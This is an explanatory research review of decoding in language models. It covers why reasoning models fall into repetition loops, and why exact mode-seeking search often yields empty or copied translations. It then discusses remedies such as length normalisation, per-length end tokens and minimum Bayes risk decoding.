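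All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and loops became less common as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. Of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of greedy responses and the one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%.

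The definition of a loop is deliberately strict. When the team also counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times, the student's loop rate rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula recurring in a calculation.

The gap between student and teacher is the most informative of these results. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, the two models would loop equally often under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of the loops. Looping was also more common on harder problems, which supports this conclusion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses on the 20 problems it found hardest, compared with 13% on the 20 easiest.

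Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that stage more often on easy problems. So a loop doesn't always mean a model has failed to solve the problem.

Ordinary instruction-following versions of some of the same models barely looped. One plausible reason is that reasoning models learn from texts full of restatements, checks and fresh starts. These are useful in moderation, but each can lead back to something the text has already covered.

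### How an easy step can beat a useful one

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways that learning errors could turn such habits into loops. They call the first "risk aversion", though it requires only that the network can't distinguish between several useful steps.

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher always takes the correct step. But which step is correct depends on the problem, and there are five candidates, each correct equally often. A student that can't tell which is correct has to use the same probabilities every time. Let q₀ be its probability for restating the fact and q₁ to q₅ its probabilities for the five candidates. Its average loss in training is

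ℓ = −0.3 log q₀ − (0.7 / 5) × (log q₁ + … + log q₅)

The student minimizes its loss by matching the overall frequencies, so q₀ = 0.30 and each of the other five probabilities is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding from the student therefore restates the fact, and restates it again if that leads back to the same point. In general, if the easy step has probability p and there are n useful candidates, the student assigns p to the easy step and (1 − p)/n to each candidate (Proposition 3.1 of the paper). With p = 0.3, two candidates would each have probability 0.35, more than the easy step, but with three or more candidates the easy step is the most probable.

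The student still gives the five useful steps a combined probability of 0.70, so plain sampling tries one of them 70% of the time. As in the tree of twelve texts, the easy step, restating the fact, is the most probable single option only because the others split their probability. Lowering the temperature therefore favours it. If each step were one token, its probability would rise from 0.30 at T = 1 to 0.48 at T = 0.5 and 0.90 at T = 0.2.

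To test the idea, the team trained small transformers to find their way through graphs with a start, a hub and five paths out from the hub, one of which ended at the goal. In the training examples, each step went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back towards the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the hub was hard to learn, since everywhere else there was one way forward. Under greedy decoding, the trained network often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. When the team shortened the paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops essentially disappeared.

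Sampling at higher temperatures got the network out of these loops but did not teach it the right path. In a version where the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths, the network reached the goal 72% of the time at T = 1, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Similarly, among the open reasoning models, the students still wrote longer responses than their teacher at temperatures where loops had largely disappeared.

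### Errors that come back

In the second mechanism, even small errors cause loops if they recur. The team changed the training examples to show random choices among the five paths, with a return to the start after each wrong choice. A perfect learner would give every path a probability of 0.20 at the hub. The trained network's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and its top choice stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept taking the same wrong path and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At temperatures above 0, the success rate was about 99%.

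Some of the persistence must come from what the network had learned about the graph, rather than from copying its own earlier choice as an induction head would. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, and the network could not have been copying that one because greedy decoding never took it. When the training examples slightly favoured paths that the walk had not yet tried, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal. This suggests that training on texts in which someone tries something new after a failure could prevent some loops, though the team has shown this effect only for these graphs.

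The graphs are much simpler than mathematical reasoning, but responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B contain similar patterns. On a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, the model repeatedly stated that each word's letters were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before the final loop and had both models continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing a key insight, compared with one of the student's.

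In another problem, about numbers divisible by 22, the student made progress but kept returning to the same mistake, and later got stuck listing the same sums. The teacher solved the problem when it took over at an earlier point, but when it continued greedily from where the student was stuck, it looped in all five attempts. Text that already repeats itself can evidently make a better model loop too.

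Self-reinforcement makes either kind of loop harder to leave, and a tiny amount of looping text in training is enough to make this feedback strong. In the graph experiments, the team replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the hub. This barely changed the network's early predictions, but the longer a loop lasted, the closer the probability of returning to the start came to 1. Without these examples, the probability did not rise this way. At T = 0.2, in the version without exploration, adding the looping examples raised the average number of returns to the start from 6 to 34.

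### Loops that survive random sampling

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. Its 700 problems include long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi, and puzzles about who is lying. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 places, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The team ran open models at three temperatures, always with truncation and a mild penalty on tokens that had already appeared. The table gives the share of problems on which six of these models looped.

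| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Statement loops only, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% | 2.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 23% | 15% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53% | 20% | 17% | 2.6% |

Raising the temperature greatly reduced statement loops but seldom eliminated them, and numerical loops often remained common. For Phi-4-reasoning, the rate of numerical loops rose from 20% at T = 0.1 to 39% at T = 1.0. Proprietary models from 2025, run with their default settings, generally looped less. The rate was about 5% for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their reasoning modes, 15% for Qwen-Plus and 16% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. Almost all of their loops were numerical.

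The rates for numerical loops may be too high, because a long run of repeated digits can be correct. One published example problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros in a row, which would count as a loop under the team's definition. The statement loops are better evidence that loops can persist at temperature 1, though they affect only a few percent of responses.

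LoopBench also complicates the finding that larger models loop less, because Duan and colleagues see no significant relation between size and looping across the models they tested. At T = 0.6, the looping rate in the distilled Qwen family falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In Qwen's own Qwen3 models, it stays near 30% from 8 billion to 32 billion. Larger size seems to reduce looping in some families and not in others, perhaps because their training differs.

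Before a model starts repeating sentences, it usually goes over the same ideas in different words and uses words such as "But" and "Wait" unusually often. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect this change from the network's internal activity. Depending on the model, the classifier flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops before the verbatim repetition began, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses that never looped.

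Once the verbatim loop starts, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops almost to zero. The network's attention goes mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones, and the recent ones are now all part of the loop. Because the entropy is so low, sampling at temperature 1 almost always chooses the same token as greedy decoding, so the loop can persist under sampling too.

### A greedy loop need not be the mode

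Greedy decoding can stay in a loop forever even if the most probable complete text contains no loop. So when a model repeats itself endlessly, that doesn't prove that endless repetition is its most probable output.

For example, when the student is at the hub, walking straight down one of the five paths takes four steps, the first with probability 0.14 and the others with probability 0.7 each, for a total probability of 0.048. Going back to the start and returning to the hub before taking a path multiplies this by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each extra round makes the complete walk about five times less probable, so the five direct walks are the most probable. Greedy decoding never finds any of them, because at the hub it always chooses going back to the start (0.30) over any single path (0.14), but a beam search of width two does find one.

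*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a company's system for documenting financial software, in which greedy decoding got stuck in repetitive loops in 75% to 80% of batch runs. Beam search of width five removed the loops when the program stopped as soon as it had five complete candidates. Without this early stopping, 60% of the outputs still repeated themselves. This single case study suggests that whether beam search gets stuck in a loop depends partly on when it stops. Early stopping does not ensure that the finished text is the most probable one.

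Unlike the student at the hub, real models have strong feedback, so repeating a loop again can lower the text's probability very little. A loop may then be the most probable text of a given length, as in the toy model with two tokens. But the mode can have any length, and a loop has to end to count as a complete text. As the next repetition becomes more certain, less probability remains for the end token.

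The GPT-2 figures also suggest that greedy loops are much less probable than the mode. At a perplexity of 1.50, a 200-token greedy passage has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³⁶, and no complete text that begins with it can be more probable. If the end token has a higher probability than that right after the prompt, an empty continuation is more probable than any text that begins with the loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that their beam search outputs became shorter as the beam got wider, which largely explains why wide beams repeated less. In one of their examples, both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL stopped immediately after the prompt when the beam width was 64 or more.

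## Why is an empty output often the most probable translation?

Translation researchers noticed the shorter outputs of wide beams two years before Holtzman and colleagues reported them for GPT-2. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) lists beam search as its sixth challenge. Older, statistical systems often relied on wide beams to find good translations. With neural networks, quality peaked at a beam width that depended on the language pair, from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). It fell at wider beams, even though they found more probable translations.

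Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so nobody could tell from these results how bad the most probable translations were. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search to find them.

### How exact search finds the mode

Every added token lowers a text's probability. So once the program has a complete translation with probability γ, it can discard any unfinished translation whose probability is below γ, along with all its continuations.

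1. Run an ordinary beam search and take the probability of its output as the first value of γ.
2. Extend the current partial translation, which is empty at the start, by one token. Try the end token first.
3. If the probability is now below γ, discard this extension and try the next token.
4. If the extension ends in the end token, it is the best complete translation so far. Store it and raise γ to its probability. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the longer partial translation.
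5. After the last token in the vocabulary, step back to the previous partial translation and continue there. When none remains, the stored translation is the mode.

This is a depth-first search, since it follows one beginning to its end before turning to the next. In the tree of twelve texts, greedy decoding sets γ to 0.06. The search first opens A, which has a probability of 0.6, but none of its ten continuations has a probability above 0.06. It then opens B, at 0.4, finds BC at 0.36, raises γ to 0.36 and discards BD.

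The pruning works well as long as γ is not tiny. A translation can begin with only one partial translation of a given length, so the probabilities of all partial translations of that length add up to at most 1, and at most 1/γ of these partial translations can have a probability of γ or more. With a γ of 0.0001, the search extends at most 10,000 partial translations of any one length, although a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, counted how many times the search ran the network in four later translation systems. For about half of the sentences, it finished within 1,000 runs, though some sentences took around 100,000 runs or more.

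No method can be this quick for every model unless P = NP. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard in general. The proof uses a model that generates m random bits, which assign true or false to the variables in a logical formula. If these values satisfy the formula, the text ends there. Otherwise the model adds one of two extra tokens at random, which halves the text's probability. Finding the mode would therefore show whether the formula can be satisfied, a problem with no known efficient solution. If it can, the mode has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the pruning rule would still let through up to 2ᵐ partial texts.

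### More than half of the modes were empty

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their search with a standard transformer on all 2,169 sentences of an English-German news test. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
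| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the end token alone. The other two methods produced usable output only because they failed to find the most probable translation. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 took ten times as long and still left search errors in 53.6% of sentences.

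Other kinds of network had the same problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network and 41.2% with a convolutional one. A larger transformer had the best BLEU score of the four systems (31.7) and the fewest empty modes, but its mode was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the standard transformer's mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

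### How one unlikely token beats twenty likely ones

Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.0001 at the first step, and each token of the best translation, including its own end token, has a probability of 0.6. If that translation has n tokens, its probability is 0.6ⁿ. At 18 tokens this is 0.000102, just above the probability of the empty output, and at 19 tokens it is 0.000061. From 19 tokens on, the empty output is more probable than the best translation, and at 40 tokens it is about 75,000 times as probable. Plain sampling still produces the empty output only about once in 10,000 tries, because the other 99.99% of the probability is spread over non-empty translations, none of which has a large share.

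These figures are close to those that Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) measured in a German-English transformer in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. Their average log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 0.00008 for an immediate end token and 0.60 for each token of the human translation, so the empty output again becomes more probable than the translation at 19 tokens. The most probable non-empty translation is usually more probable than the human one, so the empty output becomes the most probable at a somewhat greater length.

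In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched a Chinese-English system for the most probable translation of a headline about a bombing in Thailand, both overall and at each of several lengths. The empty output was the most probable overall, at about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. It was slightly less probable than the top 4-token translation, "Four people died", but more probable than the top translations of 6, 8 and 10 tokens, so the system did not always give shorter translations a higher probability.

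Yoshida and colleagues also found that the probability of an empty output fell as source sentences got longer, yet the empty output was more often the most probable one. The probability of starting with the end token fell only moderately, whereas the probability of any one full translation falls exponentially with its length.

### Why wider beams made translations worse

A narrow beam misses the empty output because it ranks low at the first step. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) gives the example of a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, where the end token ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens. Any beam narrower than that drops the empty output permanently. A wider beam keeps it, and the empty output's score then stays fixed while every other candidate loses probability with each new token. By the third step, the correct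 translation was already less probable than the empty one. The search ends when the empty output becomes the most probable candidate in the beam.

Murray and Chiang raised the beam width of a Russian-English system from 10 to 1,000. BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. BLEU fell by less than 2 points on sentences whose human translation had at most ten words, as we would expect if the wider beam lowers BLEU by replacing long outputs with short ones.

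Wide beams also find another kind of bad output. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) reports that some of the most probable "translations" were copies of the source sentence. The cause was the training data, which developers had partly collected from the web. In two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the supposed translations were largely copies of the source.

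The first token of a copy of the source sentence has a low probability, about equal to the rate of copying in the training data. After about three copied tokens, the network assigns almost all of its probability to continuing the copy. Suppose the first token has probability 0.01 and each later one 0.99. A 20-token copy then has a probability of 0.0083, over 200 times that of a 20-token translation with a probability of 0.6 per token. The beam has to be wide enough to keep the first token of the copy, but after that the copy easily outscores the translation.

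To test this, Ott and colleagues trained systems on a clean collection in which they had replaced a chosen share of the translations with copies of the source sentences. With 1% copies, BLEU at beam width 20 was 3.3 points lower than with none. With 10%, BLEU more than halved at every width above 1, but fell much less with greedy decoding. On the clean data, wider beams improved the translations. This is good evidence that copies caused much of the damage in their systems, but it doesn't explain empty outputs.

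Copying still occurs with newer data sets. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that a multilingual translation system produced output in the wrong language more often as the beam got wider. When the system was supposed to translate French into German but produced French, the output was usually close to a copy of the source sentence.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) describe a more general hazard in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. If the scores that rank candidates are noisy, a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad candidate that scores high by chance. They used beam search to guide reasoning in three 7-billion-parameter models. When they scored candidates by perplexity, no beam width did better than no search. The useful width was much larger when the scores came from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps.

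### What length normalisation repairs

The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides a translation's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the arithmetic above, the empty output has a natural log-probability of −9.2 over one token, while a translation averages −0.51 per token at any length, so the translation scores much higher. Another remedy adds a fixed reward for each token. A reward of 0.7 has about the same effect as doubling every token's probability. Such rewards predate neural networks. Shi and colleagues recall that designers of statistical systems needed a bonus for each word even though those systems had separate components to control length.

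Murray and Chiang compared both remedies on their Russian-English system, with these BLEU scores.

| Beam width | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.9 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Reward per token | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

Either correction removes nearly all of the loss, which strongly suggests that the wide-beam problem in this system was due to length. The reward needs careful tuning, however, because its best value varied from about 0.35 to 1.20 across language pairs and beam widths.

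Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation with exact search. Because a normalised score can rise as a translation grows, the simple pruning rule no longer holds, so they kept a separate bound for each length. These bounds are lower and prune less. They stopped searching on any sentence that took more than a day, so their results cover only 48.3% of the test set, evidently the easier sentences.

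| Method, on this part of the test set | BLEU | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Beam search, width 10, normalised | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact search, normalised | 36.4 | 1.03 |
| Exact search, at the length of the beam search output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search, at the length of the human translation | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Normalisation corrected the translations' lengths, but exact search still scored 0.6 points below ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model. The table also supports a milder reading, that the small loss came from the scoring rule rather than the more thorough search, since exact search did no worse than beam search when both used normalised scores. Once the length was right, the most probable translation was at least as good as beam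 search's.

Banning very short outputs did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, the most probable translation was often between 30% and 50% of the source's length. The model evidently gives too much probability to short translations in general, and the empty one is the extreme case.

Normalisation doesn't stop copies from outscoring good translations, because the two are about the same length. In the example with 0.99 per token, the copy averages a log-probability of −0.24 per token against −0.51 for the translation, so it scores higher with or without normalisation. Ott and colleagues were already dividing scores by length when they found the damage from copies. They reduced it by filtering the training data and discarding outputs that overlapped heavily with the source. Together, these changes gained 0.5 BLEU points over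 the original system.

### Label smoothing

None of this explains why the end token has a probability as high as 0.0001 at the first step. Shi and colleagues removed every pair with an empty side from their training data, so no sentence in that data ended there.

One possible cause is label smoothing, a common training technique meant to stop a network from becoming overconfident. It trains the network to give the correct next token a probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1, and to spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over all other tokens, including the end token.

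Shi and colleagues trained transformers with and without smoothing and decoded 200 sentences in each direction with a beam width of 512. Smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43.0% to 52.5% for German to English and from 42.5% to 52.5% for English to German. Between Japanese and Chinese, the share was at most 3% either way.

Label smoothing had its effect mainly by making full translations less probable. Tokens of the human translation averaged a probability of 0.60 with smoothing and 0.67 without it. Removing smoothing therefore raises the length at which an empty output becomes more probable than the human translation from 19 tokens to 23. Smoothing slightly lowered the end token's probability at the first step in both German-English directions. With a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens, the smoothing target for each wrong token is only about 0.000003, far below the end token's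 probability.

Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, found a larger effect in six translation directions with smaller training sets. They counted how often the empty output was more probable than the translation from a beam of width 5, which gives an upper limit on how often the empty output is the most probable of all. The figure was 4% to 23% without smoothing and 22% to 54% with it. Smoothing makes the problem worse, but neither experiment supports it as the only cause.

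Peters and Martins also replaced the softmax with a function called entmax, which can set a token's probability to exactly zero. Without smoothing, the empty output was then more probable than beam search's translation in fewer than 1% of cases for every translation direction. With strong smoothing, the rate rose again in some directions, to a high of 44% for English to Romanian.

### One end token for every length

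Shi and colleagues suspect a second cause, the end token itself. A network computes a token's logit by combining a vector that represents the current position with a fixed vector for that token. The end token's vector has to work at every position where a sentence might end. The network distinguishes these positions from the others imperfectly, so it gives the end token some probability at positions where no training sentence ended, including the first.

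If this is right, leakage should be greater when the length of a translation is harder to predict. Shi and colleagues removed the English-German pairs with unusual lengths and retrained the system, without label smoothing. Empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20.0% when they kept the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length, and to 1.0% when they kept 50%. Unpredictable length doesn't fully explain empty outputs, though. After the milder filtering, English-German lengths were about as predictable as Japanese-Chinese ones, yet empty outputs were ten times as common in English-German.

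Their most direct test gave every length its own end token, so a seven-token translation ended with a different symbol from an eight-token one. Empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German to English and to 2.0% for English to German. For German to English, the probability of stopping immediately fell from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 20 trillion. The new end tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, but that can't explain the result, because 43.0% of outputs were empty when the team trained with a single end token and no smoothing.

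This is the strongest causal evidence about empty outputs, but it is weaker evidence about short outputs in general, because wide-beam German-English translations were still only 74% as long as the human ones with separate end tokens.

### Probabilities that must add up at every step

Murray and Chiang attribute the problem to local normalisation, the rule that the next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every step. If a network gives a wrong beginning too much probability, later steps can't reduce it, because the probabilities of all the continuations must still add up to that of the beginning. Researchers call this label bias.

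In one toy example, a system translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word and must choose "a" or "an" before it chooses the noun. "A" is more probable, but its probability is split among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird". "An" can be followed only by "autogyro", which gets all of its probability, so "an autogyro" is the most probable translation.

The end token is an extreme case because nothing follows it, so the empty output's probability is simply the end token's probability at the first step. For the best translation to be more probable than the empty output, the network has to make that first-step probability lower than the probability of the whole translation, before generating any of it. Murray and Chiang compare this to setting a budget in advance. For a 40-token translation in the earlier arithmetic, the end token's probability would have to be below about one in a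 billion.

This explains well why a small error at the first step matters so much. But the experiments don't isolate local normalisation as the cause, since a length correction would help regardless of what made short outputs too probable. Murray and Chiang also expected the bias to be worse in weaker models, but training on less data produced no clear trend. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lost 2.4 BLEU points with all the data, 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a tenth. A 2016 experiment by Shen and colleagues supports the explanation better. They trained on the expected BLEU score of whole translations, and according to Shi and colleagues, the length problem then disappeared.

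Local normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained the same kind of transformer to translate and to correct grammar, both without label smoothing. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction levelled off at a width of about 10 and never got worse, and beyond that width beam search always found the most probable output. A sentence has few reasonable corrections, and the single best one had about 40% of the probability on average. In translation, the probability is split among so many acceptable wordings that a mistake with a probability of one in ten thousand can be more probable than any of them.

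### Exact search on newer systems

Researchers have repeated the experiment, though mostly on systems of the same general type. Yoshida and colleagues applied exact search to MarianMT, a publicly available Chinese-English system, and found that the most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of source sentences. In the four systems that Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained in 2022, even beam search with a width of 500 missed the most probable translation for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair.

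Many newer translation systems are large language models trained further on translations. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited the six challenges of 2017 with Llama 2 models and concluded that the beam search problem may no longer apply to them. But that conclusion rests on beam search, which can miss an empty output even when it is the most probable one. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, compared a dedicated translation network with Tower+, a language model adapted for translation. They tried beam widths only up to 7, because earlier work had shown that very wide beams don't help.

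No one seems to have published an exact search on a language model adapted for translation. It should be feasible, since Yoshida and colleagues used a single graphics processor to run an exact search on general-purpose LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. They also found that the most probable output was empty for many inputs.

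## Does a bad mode mean a bad model?

Most researchers who studied the empty translations took them as a sign that something was wrong with the models. A system that had learned to translate, they reasoned, would not prefer an empty page to every possible translation. They blamed the rule that next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every step, or maximum-likelihood training, or both. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that this reasoning rests on an unspoken assumption, namely that a program ought to output the mode. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the field's name for searching for the mode.)

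The biased coin's most probable sequence of 16 tosses is all heads, but anyone who judged the coin by that sequence would conclude that it never lands tails. Similarly, a translation system whose mode is far too short may still produce samples of the right length on average.

Eikema and Aziz also reject the charge of label bias. Murray and Chiang had argued that a network can't take probability back from a wrong beginning. According to Eikema and Aziz, this constraint limits what a model can represent only if the model must choose words before it has seen the whole input, as in simultaneous translation. An ordinary translation network reads the full source sentence before it writes its first word. It could therefore give "a" and "an" the correct probabilities, and by the chain rule, correct next-token probabilities yield the correct probability for every text. They grant that the constraint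 may still affect which probabilities the network learns.

### What a thousand samples contain

To examine the whole distribution, Eikema and Aziz trained transformers to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. The German data had 5.9 million sentence pairs, and the other two languages had far fewer. They trained without label smoothing because it would distort the probabilities, then drew 1,000 plain samples for each source sentence. The source sentences came from a held-out part of the training collections and from separate test sets. The ranges below show the variation across language directions.

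| | Held-out sentences, all languages | German test set | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability that the samples covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the samples included the beam search output | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

Even in the best case, 1,000 samples covered less than 60% of the probability. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they covered almost none of it, and for more than nine sentences in ten they did not include the beam search output. When all 1,000 samples differ, counting them doesn't help identify the most probable translation.

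Empty outputs were rare. At least one turned up for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the held-out sentences, and for those sentences, about 1.2 in every 1,000 samples were empty. The average probability of an empty output was therefore very roughly between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 3,000. That is close to the probabilities that other teams read directly from their networks, so the two sides agree about the facts but disagree about whether such a rare output is important evidence about the model.

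Eikema and Aziz then compared the samples with human translations of the held-out sentences. They compared length, single words, pairs of adjacent words, and ordered pairs of words that could have others between them. In most cases the samples were close to the human translations. Beam search output was usually too short, and by nearly every measure it resembled the training data least. The networks had evidently learned much about length and word use that beam search output doesn't reflect.

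These statistics are a fairly coarse test, though, since a translation can have the right length and plausible word pairs and still be wrong. They also come only from sentences like those in the training data. In most translation directions, a single sample scored much worse than beam search when compared with human translations.

A good model should learn some of this spread. In their comparison of translation with grammar correction, Stahlberg and colleagues measured how much human versions of the same sentence differ by the average number of edits needed to turn one into another. The more the human translations of a sentence differed, the less total probability the model gave to its 100 best outputs (a rank correlation of −0.53). But they also concluded that models tend to spread probability too widely when a task allows many answers, so human variety doesn't explain all of the spread.

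### Choosing a translation without seeking the mode

A translation program still has to output one translation. A single random sample may be poor, and Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, a rule that speech recognition researchers were using by 2000. It chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might have written:

h* = argmax_h Σ_y P(y | x) × u(y, h)

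Here x is the source sentence, h is a candidate translation, and the utility u(y, h) scores how good h would be if y were the correct translation. "Argmax" means the h that makes the sum largest. The sum runs over all possible translations, which are too many to add up, so the program approximates it.

1. Draw S plain samples from the model.
2. For each sample, compute its average utility when each of the samples in turn serves as the correct translation.
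3. Output the sample with the highest average.

Searching for the mode is a special case of this rule. If u is 1 when two translations are identical and 0 otherwise, the sum is P(h | x), which is largest at the mode. Suppose the empty output has probability 0.04, and 96 translations with the same meaning have probability 0.01 each. Under exact matching, the empty output scores 0.04 and each translation scores only 0.01. If u is instead 1 for any two outputs with the same meaning, each translation scores 0.96 and the empty output still scores 0.04.

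In practice, u measures similarity between texts. The lecture slides *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making* (Aziz and Eikema, 2025) illustrate this with five samples for a Dutch sentence about the nice weather, one of which is empty. One of the full translations has similarities of 0.88 to 0.91 with the other three and −0.10 with the empty output. An empty sample therefore does little harm, because it resembles none of the others.

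Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples per sentence in their own test. They used METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference translation, both as the utility and to score the final output. The table gives the results on the test sets. The last column shows the score the program would get by using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples.

| Direction | One sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30 samples |
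|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

MBR did clearly better than beam search into Nepali and Sinhala, slightly worse from them into English, and clearly worse in both directions on German news. The paper describes MBR as consistently better for Nepali and Sinhala, but that holds only for the held-out sentences, where it led in all four directions by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Using METEOR twice probably also helped MBR. More encouragingly, the last column shows that even 30 random samples usually include a good translation, though it is difficult to recognise without the human translation.

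Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, independently tested MBR decoding and found that it did not generally outperform beam search. Its output scored best on whichever measure they had used as the utility, and it had the same biases as that measure. On German-French, MBR output averaged between 18.0 and 20.9 tokens depending on the utility, compared with 20.2 for human translations and 20.0 for plain samples. But MBR's quality rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 5 to 100, whereas beam search often gets worse as the beam widens.

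Müller and Sennrich's experiment with copied sentences is the best evidence that the decoding rule is partly responsible. When about 10% of the translations in the training data were copies of the source, beam search produced copies about half the time. With the same network, MBR decoding produced them less than 10% of the time. Müller and Sennrich admit that the setting is artificial, since developers can easily remove copies from their data. But researchers had usually attributed this fault to the model or its training, and changing only the decoding rule removed most of it.

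More recent work has improved the results. According to Aziz and Eikema, MBR outperforms beam search in translation when the utility is a neural network trained to judge translations. But this takes a lot of computing time, because comparing each of 100 samples with every other takes 9,900 comparisons. Such a utility also misses some errors. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, cite a study in which MBR with one popular neural measure made more mistakes with names and numbers, to which the measure was not sensitive enough. MBR can also choose only among the texts it has sampled, as *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

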